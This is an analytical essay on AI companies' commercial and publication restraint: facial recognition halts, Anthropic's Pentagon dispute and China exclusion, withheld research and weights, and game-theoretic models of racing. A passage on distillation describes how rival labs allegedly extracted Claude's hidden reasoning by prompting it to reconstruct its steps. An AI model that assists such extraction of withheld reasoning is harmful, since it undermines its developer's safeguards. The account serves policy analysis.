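Over four days in June 2020, during the protests after the police killing of George Floyd, three large technology companies announced limits on facial recognition.

| Company | What it refused | How long | What it did later |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | To sell general-purpose facial recognition to anyone | No end date | Agreed in 2023 to build a system for the British government that includes face matching |
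| Amazon | To let police use the face-matching feature of its Rekognition software | One year | Extended the halt in 2021 without an end date |
| Microsoft | To sell facial recognition to American police departments | Until a national law governed its use | Barred American police in 2024 from using OpenAI models on its cloud for facial recognition |

The companies gave up little revenue. Microsoft said it wasn't selling the technology to American police departments anyway, and Amazon's best-known police customer, a sheriff's office in Oregon, had reportedly been paying about $7 a month.

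The halts kept three companies out of the business, but police still had access to facial recognition because specialists such as Clearview AI, NEC and Idemia already supplied it. In 2023 Clearview's chief executive said that American police had used its software for almost a million searches.

### Companies under Chinese control

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in countries it doesn't support, such as China. Its terms already excluded customers inside those countries. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explained that some Chinese firms had gained access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere, and that Chinese law could compel them to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. The Decoder reported that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba might be affected.

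Anthropic's ban on sales to Chinese-owned firms was new because it was a public rule based on who owned the customer, as TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) pointed out. OpenAI's products were already unavailable in China, as Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) noted, so Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) was not quite right to call the ban the first time an American AI company had limited sales there.

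TRT World put the possible revenue loss in the hundreds of millions of dollars. The net loss may have been smaller, because Anthropic has usually had more demand than computing capacity and could sell some of the freed capacity to other customers.

Within about a day of the exclusion, the Chinese lab Zhipu was offering free usage to Claude customers who switched. Such customers bring their new supplier revenue and experience, so the exclusion may have helped Chinese labs a little, even though it denied them Claude.

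Anthropic was still enforcing the rule in February 2026, when it accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. Preventing this practice, called distillation, had been one of its reasons for the exclusion. The accusation suggests the rule made access harder without ending it. It also shows that Anthropic had a commercial reason to exclude these companies, since some were trying to copy its product. The policy counts as restraint only to the extent that Anthropic gave up sales it would otherwise have wanted.

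### The Defense Department dispute

**What Anthropic refused.** American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy was looser for military work than for commercial use. It allowed offensive cyber operations, for instance, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

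That autumn the department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI made forms of surveillance possible that existing law wasn't written to address.

On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a designation meant for companies that might let an adversary sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

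The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the label and said no military contractor could do business with the company. Anthropic replied that the law applied only to the use of Claude on the department's own contracts.

**The revenue at stake.** In court statements reported by The Standard, Anthropic's executives said they expected to lose more than $150 million in annual recurring revenue immediately, and that hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 revenue were at risk from Defense Department work alone. If the wider ban stood, they feared losing several billion. Anthropic gave these estimates while asking for emergency relief, so it had reason to stress the worst case. The estimates also combine the loss of the department's business, which Anthropic could have expected when it refused the department's terms, with losses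 from the punishment, which made up most of the potential billions.

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours, but replacing Claude took much longer. In June, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) described the department testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, and Fortune (2026) reported that the department had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models. The department had planned to finish by the end of August but, according to 정 (2026) in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, missed that date because Claude was built into so many systems, including the Maven Smart System. It had stopped using Claude by 5 October.

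For about seven months, the military kept using Claude even though it had called the model's maker a security risk. TechSpot noted that the military had used Claude in the war with Iran.

**Public and employee reaction.** The dispute seems to have helped Anthropic with consumers. On 28 February Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store, according to an article reposted by LightSource. In California, 38 employees of major AI companies told the court that the government's actions would discourage open debate about the technology's risks. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic in its Washington case from OpenAI and Google employees, retired military officers, 149 former judges and a group of Catholic theologians. Some people at the companies gaining Anthropic's business thus thought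 the government had treated it wrongly, but their employers still took the work.

The government had acted against Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic challenged those actions in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against it for criticising them in public, had denied it a fair process, and had no legal basis for the ban on contractors. She noted that Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security a few days before declaring it a danger. Her ruling left the department free to choose another supplier.

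The federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on 25 September in a separate case under a 2018 procurement security law. The judges held, by two votes to one, that the department "had ample support" for treating Claude as a risk in its systems (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse thought the court would probably agree, because it had overturned rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

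The rulings are compatible, and together they let the department bar Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work on them, but not from those contractors' other work. Other federal agencies continued to use Anthropic's models, including Mythos.

Anthropic kept both restrictions but continued trying to sell to the military. On 4 March, the day after the department made its formal determination, the official leading the negotiations sent Anthropic new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". The two sides didn't reach a deal. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic warned investors that government actions could reduce its revenue and damage its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

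### When others follow

In all four cases the refused customers had alternatives. How quickly they could switch depended mostly on how much they had built around the old product. Police departments already had other suppliers for facial recognition, while the Pentagon needed months to remove Claude. A refusal can therefore delay a use even when it doesn't prevent it, but the Pentagon avoided most of the disruption by keeping Claude until the replacements were ready.

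A refusal sets a norm if the companies that could take the business adopt the same rule, or if lawmakers do. The facial recognition halts came closest to setting one. Three large companies acted together, and Microsoft tied its halt to a future law. Boston and Portland restricted facial recognition later in 2020, and the European Union's 2024 AI Act limited police use of live facial recognition in public places. But San Francisco had passed a ban in 2019, before any of the companies acted, and the 2020 protests put pressure on both companies and cities, so it is hard to say how much the halts contributed to the later laws.

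The companies that joined the halts had little police revenue to lose, while the specialists, which had much more at stake, carried on. This is probably typical. A refusal spreads most easily among companies that don't need the business, and those are usually the companies whose refusal matters least to the customer.

Norms can also weaken when the business they discourage becomes more attractive. For some years after Maven, it was fairly normal for AI companies to stay away from weapons. OpenAI's usage policy prohibited military work until January 2024, and Google kept its pledge against weapons work for another year. By the time of the Pentagon dispute, both companies were competing for defence contracts.

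Anthropic's refusal has had mixed effects so far. OpenAI said its Pentagon agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. A few days later, after public criticism, it strengthened the wording on surveillance. In a memo to staff, Amodei dismissed the deal's safety provisions as "safety theater". Still, OpenAI evidently felt it had to defend its terms on these two points, which it might not have done if Anthropic had quietly given way.

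In January 2026 Hegseth had ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He also told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. If all the leading labs had insisted on the same two limits, the department would have had to accept them or use a weaker model, but because only Anthropic insisted, it could buy from the others. The punishment also gave those companies a reason not to copy Anthropic. Trade associations for government contractors told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment.

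### Should a company decide?

Many people who don't dispute Anthropic's views on surveillance or weapons might still object to its refusal, because voters can't remove Amodei the way they can remove a government that misuses its powers. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Anthropic, said, for example, that at a meeting in December 2025 the company's leaders had told the department it would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to one of the limits. A commander in the middle of an operation can't reasonably wait for a supplier's permission.

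The majority of the appeals court held that the defence secretary was responsible for weighing the risks of a new technology for the military.

Anthropic replies that declining to sell something isn't a veto. Amodei agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that if the model doesn't meet the government's needs, the government can just not buy it (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)). On Michael's example, Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy.

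The reply works well for autonomous weapons, because Anthropic's main objection was that the product wasn't good enough. A manufacturer is well placed to judge that, and most people would want it to speak up. Surveillance is a harder case, because Anthropic was judging what the law ought to forbid, which is normally up to Congress. But a company can reasonably decline to take part while Congress catches up, as long as the government remains free to buy from another company.

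If one lab's model were far ahead of the rest, or if every lab refused the same use, the government would have no good alternative and a refusal would work much more like a veto. So a refusal is easiest to defend when it is least likely to change what the government does. A lab that hopes other labs will refuse too has to accept that the democratic objection will become stronger if they do.

A lab can partly answer the objection by setting its limits before a customer depends on the model and then keeping them stable. Anthropic did fairly well on this, since both restrictions had been in its military usage policy from the start and the department, not Anthropic, wanted to change the terms.

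The reply also depends on a company losing only the sale when it refuses. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the appeals court's decision leaves American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). If the decision stands, a lab that turns down military terms will have to consider whether the government might also exclude it from other companies' defence work.

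## Publishing less

A rival that a lab refuses to sell to can still learn from the lab's work. Its researchers can read the lab's papers, download any model whose weights the lab has published, or collect answers from the lab's models through someone else's account. The lab can make each of these harder without anyone else's agreement.

Publishing less slows the labs behind a frontier lab without slowing its own research, whereas the other options slow the lab itself or limit what people can do with its models. Any gain in safety depends mostly on what the lab does with its longer lead.

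### Research papers

A good paper saves its readers from having to run the failed experiments themselves. In June 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, and OpenAI used it in the first GPT a year later. Nobody knows how long OpenAI would have needed to develop something similar without it.

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, its mix of training data and the compute used to train it. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 left out all of these, along with the training method, citing both competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time. In May 2023, Google's report on PaLM 2 also left out the model's size.

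Frontier labs have published long documents about how they test their models, but little about how they train them. The average score on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers out of 100 on what they disclose, fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Some of the questions also changed between the two years, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules. According to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), which quoted the article, the company now waited six months before releasing "strategic" papers on generative AI, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher couldn't imagine DeepMind releasing the transformer papers under the new rules. According to joshuaberkowitz.us,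 a personal blog, DeepMind replied that it still published hundreds of papers a year.

If the leading labs are only a few months apart, as Amodei says, a six-month embargo lasts longer than most leads. By the time the paper comes out, the closest rivals have probably found the idea or moved past it, and everyone else still gets to read it. A lab that uses an embargo to protect its lead therefore gives up much less than one that never publishes.

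Publishing less did not keep DeepMind ahead. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the company had lost ground to OpenAI and Anthropic and that its Gemini 3.5 Pro model had missed three release deadlines. Three engineers blamed a failure to prioritise coding, a problem that withholding papers was very unlikely to fix.

Withholding a method also doesn't hide that it exists. OpenAI announced o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and gave few details of how it had trained it. Just over four months later, the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek might have been faster if OpenAI had published its full method, but the secrecy evidently didn't delay it by years.

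### Model weights

Someone who downloads a model's weights can run it, retrain it for new purposes and use it to generate as much training data as they want. They can match the published model immediately, but they don't get the original data or the training method, so they still have to work out how to build the next one.

Sam Altman announced in March 2025 that OpenAI would publish the weights of a language model for the first time since GPT-2. In June he postponed the release until later in the summer, saying the researchers had done something unexpected that was worth waiting for. In July, about a week before the new launch date, he delayed it again for more safety tests, because OpenAI couldn't take the weights back once they were out.

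OpenAI released the models, gpt-oss, on 5 August. It had first trained a copy to be as dangerous in biology and hacking as the company could make it, and judged that even this copy fell short of OpenAI's "High" threshold. Only the July delay of about three weeks was restraint for safety reasons.

Meta has retreated further. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called open-source AI "the path forward". A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source, and in April 2026 the company launched Muse Spark without publishing the weights. Alibaba, one of the main publishers of open-weight models, had withheld the weights of its largest model, Qwen3-Max, in September 2025.

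Followers and attackers could still download many open-weight models in 2026, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Keeping one lab's weights private makes a large difference only if its model would have been the best available for download. This is true of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose strongest models are months ahead of any open-weight model.

### Outputs and visible reasoning

A rival that can only query a model can also distil it by training its own model on the answers. Labs routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

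DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on R1 suggests that distillation is much better for catching up with the strongest models than for overtaking them. The researchers took a model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters and trained one copy with large-scale reinforcement learning. That copy solved 47% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition. They distilled R1 into another copy by training it on about 800,000 examples, most of which contained R1's written-out reasoning, and it solved 72.6%. But the researchers thought that going beyond the strongest existing models would still take better base models and more reinforcement learning.

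According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the three Chinese labs that the company accused in February 2026 had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude:

| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | What it was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers for reinforcement learning, and replies that avoid politically censored topics |
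| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, computer use and vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and tool use |

Anthropic wrote that the rapid advances of these labs depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but did not estimate how large a part. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges, so this campaign alone probably explains little of its progress. But 150,000 well-chosen examples are almost a fifth of the number DeepSeek used to transform a small model in its own experiment.

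Anthropic competes with the three labs and used the accusation to argue for stricter controls on chip exports, so it had reasons to make the effect sound large. Fortune (2026) also questioned where the line was between what the labs were accused of and standard industry practice.

Labs have tried to make their models harder to copy by hiding how they reason. OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning, partly, it said, for competitive advantage. Google and Anthropic switched to summaries in 2025. This helps, but Anthropic described two ways around it. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, and Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning from what it could see.

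Since making the accusations, Anthropic has continued to sell Claude widely, with more detection and stricter checks on the kinds of account the labs had abused. Moonshot has published the weights of Kimi K3, but how much of that model came from Claude is unknown.

Keeping a model from the public protects its outputs far better than any of these measures. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. MiniMax couldn't have done that with a model like Mythos Preview, which only vetted organisations could use.

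### What a longer lead is worth

Suppose a leader improves by one month's worth of progress each month, and a follower working alone would manage 0.8. The follower also copies, which closes a fraction k of the remaining gap each month. Then

monthly change in the lead = 1 − 0.8 − k × lead

If k is 5%, the lead settles at four months, because at that point copying exactly offsets the follower's slower research. If the leader halves k to 2.5% by publishing less, the lead eventually doubles to eight months, but after a year it is only about five months.

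The leader could then stop for about five weeks and still be four months ahead. On these numbers, a year of much greater secrecy would offset most of a six-week delay like Anthropic's. The inputs are invented, and Gan's more detailed model of a follower also depends on an assumption about how much of the follower's progress comes from diffusion. Still, the example suggests that a lab should start protecting its methods well before it expects to need the extra time.

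Publishing less matters for safety only if the leading lab uses its lead to slow down. If it keeps its methods secret but continues at the same pace, it reaches dangerous capabilities just as soon, with fewer competitors close behind. Some people would welcome that if they trusted the leader more than its competitors, while others would worry about one company having so much power.

For the same reason, secrecy is poor evidence that a lab is making a sacrifice. Companies in most industries hide their methods from competitors, and a lab with no interest in safety would too. Secrecy is better evidence when it hurts the lab, as when OpenAI delayed gpt-oss after publicly promising it, or when the lab later gives up some of its lead. Anthropic's pretraining delay makes its secrecy somewhat easier to defend, because the company is using at least six weeks of its lead.

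### What outsiders lose

Much safety research needs the same things that would help a lab that is trying to catch up. Researchers who want to study a model's internal activity need its weights, and those who want to know whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones need to read its reasoning. When the leading labs withhold both, outsiders have to study weaker models and hope that the results carry over to the leading ones.

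Safety methods also spread between companies largely through publication. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains that legal and social barriers make it hard for competitors to share detailed information privately, so their researchers read one another's papers, model documentation and risk reports. She finds that these documents rarely contain enough practical detail for another lab to try a method on its own models, and she doesn't think the industry can develop serious safety standards until they include it.

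She accepts that complete openness is impossible because labs need to redact some material to protect intellectual property. Some safety methods, such as training on human ratings, also make models more capable, so publishing them speeds up rivals too.

A lab that controls what it publishes can also hide results that are merely embarrassing. Sherwood News reported in *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* that the Financial Times's sources said DeepMind had held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than others. Publishing such work would do little to help a rival build a better model, but customers and safety researchers would want to know about it.

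Anthropic's August risk report put the speed-up from AI below a factor of two. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. That wording would not have revealed any research secrets.

### The redactions in METR's assessment

METR's later study of how fast Anthropic is improving was a much harder case. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. METR could freely state its main conclusions and tell readers whether they depended on redacted evidence. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some items were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

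Anthropic had relied on private evidence before. In April it attributed Mythos Preview's jump in ability to human research, not help from AI, but conceded that its most direct evidence for this was the hardest to substantiate in public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found no specific redactions to comment on in Anthropic's February risk report, but noted that the report drew heavily on unpublished tests, monitoring and a staff survey.

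The case for the redactions is fairly strong. If Anthropic has found a way to improve its models twice as fast, describing it could let several other labs do the same. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish gave this as one of his reasons. A company that wants the field to slow down has a good reason not to publish such a method, even if it also has a commercial one.

But the public loses the evidence it most needs to judge how urgent a slowdown is. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) draws as one of its central conclusions from METR's work that nothing yet observed would prevent further acceleration. Mowshowitz regretted Anthropic's redactions on this point.

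AI Evaluator Forum's September open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), asked labs to let embedded evaluators keep full editorial control and to support openness about their methods and findings. More than 100 people had signed it. KSL reported that McCandlish considers the METR study separate from the work of Anthropic's embedded evaluators. Those evaluators will still face the same conflict.

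On 27 November Liam Byrne, chair of the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused a week later. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) accepted that the redactions made it hard for others to verify METR's work and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

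Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy of the material by 11 December. He argued that Anthropic's reasons for not publishing it did not rule out showing it privately to a parliamentary committee. He also wrote that the refusal reinforced concerns that labs were putting competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne is right that the two requests are different. A confidential copy would not give rivals a road map unless someone leaked it. Each additional reader makes a leak more likely, and politicians may not be equipped to interpret the evidence. Anthropic might therefore reasonably prefer to brief technical staff at the UK AI Security Institute, which it already works with. But White's letter didn't offer the committee any such alternative.

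### The published loss curves

On 4 December, a month after the redacted assessment, Anthropic published its pretraining loss figures, which labs normally guard closely. OpenAI had released its own on 22 November. Kaplan called OpenAI's article a valuable contribution and wrote that he was "responding in kind".

Anthropic's published loss curve begins with the first Claude in 2023 and ends with three unreleased models, dated August, September and November 2026. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the November model has a much lower loss than Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest model on sale, and scores well above it. OpenAI's figures also include an unreleased model from November. Anyone can see from these figures roughly how far the labs' private models had moved ahead of their products.

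A loss curve helps rivals much less than a training recipe would, because it shows how good another lab's models have become but not how to match them. The disclosure that most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed fewer than 10^26 operations may have been more useful to rivals. A lab that was behind and had limited chips learned that it could make a lot of progress with better methods, and might invest more in finding them.

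Publishing the curves could also add to the pressure to race, since each company showed the other that it had something stronger in reserve. Openness isn't necessarily a sacrifice either. Anthropic's curve was flattering, and a lab might publish evidence of a powerful unreleased model just to impress customers and investors.

Anthropic's two decisions are fairly consistent, because it published how much its models had improved and withheld what caused the improvement. This is sensible for most purposes, since outsiders can follow the pace of progress but rivals have to do their own research.

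The line works badly for recursive self-improvement, because the danger depends partly on what is causing the progress. If human researchers made a few lucky discoveries, progress may slow again once the lab has used them up, but if AI is doing most of the research, each new model may speed up development of the next. The loss curve could look the same in both cases, and the evidence that would distinguish them is also the most likely to help a rival.

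## How rivals respond, and whether restraint changes anything

A lab can delay its models, cut its research or keep its methods secret, but it can't stop its rivals from carrying on. Many people in the industry think this makes acting alone futile. In the summer of 2026 Axios described a growing consensus that progress might soon have to slow, but that "no single lab can afford to pull the brake alone". The argument has four premises:

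- Rivals will not slow down when one lab does.
- They will soon catch up with it.
- A frontier led by those rivals would be more dangerous.
- The lab that held back would lose influence over the industry and could not regain it.

If rivals carry on and soon catch up, restraint gains the world almost no time. If they are also more reckless, and the careful lab has lost its influence, restraint makes things worse.

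### What rivals did in autumn 2026

OpenAI's second pause began on 20 September, and Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 is dated two days later. Anthropic did not wait for OpenAI, but it had presumably planned the launch well in advance, so the timing doesn't show that it took advantage of the pause.

Rivals were more willing to offer verbal support. According to Karpf, Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's September essay. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also voiced support (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*). In his reply, Altman backed safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, but added that pacing did not mean stopping innovation (Kanchwala, *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*).

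Some of this support led to a commitment on 29 September, when Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and does not limit how fast the labs develop AI (Gan, 2026, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*). Two weeks before the accord, Anthropic had promised to host outside evaluators, so its rivals did move towards something it had started alone, though the White House may have influenced them more than Anthropic's example did.

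Anthropic announced its six-week training delay on 30 November. A few hours later OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. The post proposed limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people, and also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". In a separate statement quoted in Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026), Altman said the limits could rise over time as confidence in safety grew.

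Neither Landymore nor Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that OpenAI would delay anything itself. The next day Gangwar asked whether any other company would slow down too, and by 5 December no other lab appears to have announced a matching delay. Five days is a short time to change a training schedule, and a lab might slow down without announcing it. So far the autumn's restraint has led to agreement in principle, audits and an exchange of loss figures, but no known change to a rival's training plans.

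OpenAI paused after accidents in its own systems, so its pauses are not evidence that labs respond to each other. They may still have reduced how much ground Anthropic lost to OpenAI by delaying. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post noted that OpenAI had lost about as much time to safety problems that autumn as Anthropic was now giving up.

Labs would also find it easier to respond to a slowdown they could see coming. In early September Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the temporary slowdowns were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. Anthropic disclosed its delay on the last day of the month the training run was supposed to start, so rivals had little chance to plan around it.

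### When a firm would slow down out of self-interest

Fudenberg and Koh ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them. In their game, each firm chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing) at every moment. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

There is no danger while both firms' AI stays at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm goes above it, a disaster can happen at any time, and the risk never falls as that firm goes further above it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β.

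The result depends on the "effective hazard", a single number for the danger of both firms racing from the threshold. In an equilibrium, neither firm can do better by changing only its own strategy.

| Effective hazard | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Both firms race, and they can't sustain a safe pace |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Both racing and pacing are possible |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing is possible, but always racing is not |

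If α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case between them, where the effective hazard is 0.9. The leader starts at the safety threshold, slightly ahead of its rival. If the leader slows to the speed of safety progress and the rival does the same after catching up, neither firm is in danger again.

But if the rival will race whatever happens, a leader that slows down gives up its lead for a short safe period. It earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races immediately. Even this 1.5% difference is enough to make the leader race. The danger is the same in both cases, so whether the leader slows down depends entirely on what it expects its rival to do.

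In this game, a leader may pause alone because only the most capable AI creates risk. While the leader is ahead, it controls the danger to its own profits, and a follower adds none until it catches up. When the effective hazard is above the upper cutoff, the leader gains by holding back for a while, even if its rival always races, because the added safety is worth more to it than the part of the lead it loses. This is true even if the leader cares only about its own profits. Firms that also cared about harm to society would slow down more readily.

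A leader that is already far above the safety threshold may race forever, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up. A lab that postpones restraint could therefore find that restraint is no longer in its interest, even though the danger is greater.

Secrecy also makes pacing harder. Suppose rivals can see a firm's progress only when it deploys a model, a time L after developing it. If the safe pace is a fraction g of full speed, a firm that secretly switches to full speed gains a lead of (1 − g) × L before anyone notices. With g at one half and L at six months, that lead is three months of full-speed progress. The rival can then start racing too, but it can't close the gap.

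If the hazard is high enough, the firms can keep pacing however long it takes them to see each other's progress. If it is low, they can't keep pacing at all, and if it is moderate, they can do so only when that lag is short enough. So a lab that holds back releases without disclosing what it has may make mutual restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could help by revealing progress before a model is deployed.

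Nobody has measured the effective hazard for real labs, so we don't know which row of the table applies to them. Both firms in the game also agree about the danger. Carlsmith points out that a developer who doesn't believe in the danger may race regardless of what others do, and wouldn't want an agreement to slow down either. On the other hand, safety progress in the game has a fixed speed, which leaves out any benefit from using a pause to speed up safety research.

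### Three labs and one prize

In Gan's model of competing labs, rivals have a stronger reason to race. Three labs each choose how much of their compute to use for capability research. A lab that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three. Gan sets the inputs so that the labs each use 50% of their compute for this research, finish in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe.

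A lab accepts one more month of delay only if this reduces the cumulative hazard by at least

hurdle = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly an earlier finish improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. If N = 3, r = 0.0025, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the hurdle is about 0.083. For comparison, a 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39.

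If one rule set the same research share for every lab, the hurdle would be only r, or 0.0025. No lab would gain on the others by going faster, and whoever set the rule would weigh the danger to all of them. Most of the difference between this hurdle and the one competing labs face comes from the contest for the prize. But Gan chose κ to make the labs race at the assumed speed, so κ is an estimate of how strong the contest would have to be to produce that speed and doesn't measure the actual contest.

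The table shows what happens when one lab holds back and the other two respond.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one lab holds back | Risk if all three do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

The rivals slow down somewhat in every case. When one competitor almost drops out, each remaining lab is more likely to win the prize and so has more to lose in a catastrophe. But a month's head start matters more when there are only two serious contenders. If the prize is small compared with what the labs would earn anyway, this second effect can be stronger, and a little restraint by one lab then makes its rivals speed up. Gan's baseline is exactly on the boundary between slowing down and speeding up, so the rivals hardly respond to small changes.

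Gan concludes that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, bringing only 27% to 30% of the benefit. That is close to a proportional share, since the lab is one of three. If a single company really could cut the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 57%, its restraint would not be futile.

Audits like those in the White House accord would leave the labs competing. If all three labs raised safety work from 5% to 25% of their compute, they would also raise capability research to 75%, and the risk would fall only to 54%. A shared limit on research, with the same 25% safety share, would reduce the risk to about 4%.

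If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and they would all slow to about the pace a common rule would set. In practice, labs would publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals could use whatever they published.

### How soon rivals catch up

Amodei estimated both the gap to Chinese models and the gap between American labs in the passage of his November essay that StanislavKrym quoted. The best evidence on open-weight models comes from tests of hacking ability.

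| Who is behind | Gap to the leading American models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Other leading American labs | Rarely more than a few months | Amodei, November 2026 |
| Chinese models | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months | Amodei, November 2026 |
| Open-weight models, on hacking | 4 to 7 months | UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 |
| Open-weight models, on hacking | 6 to 7 months | Barry, using Epoch AI's index |

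Amodei has an interest in making the gaps sound small, because a six-week delay then looks like a larger sacrifice. But the estimates for open-weight models are in a similar range and come from people who don't run a lab. Most of these comparisons use models that outsiders can test, so they can miss progress a lab is keeping to itself.

A follower six months behind doesn't necessarily need six months to catch a leader that has stopped. Part of its progress comes from copying the leader, and there is less left to copy as the gap closes. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works this out for two countries, one leading and one following. If copying closes a fraction δ of the gap each month, and u is the follower's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research when the leader stops, then

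catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ

With δ at about 13% and u at 3.9, the follower starts six months behind and takes 12 months to catch up.

The 12-month catch-up time is an assumption, though. Gan took it and the six-month lag from the AI Futures Project and calculated what would have to be true for both to hold. In the full model, which also allows research to speed up, copying at first has to supply 81% of the follower's progress, a share nobody has measured.

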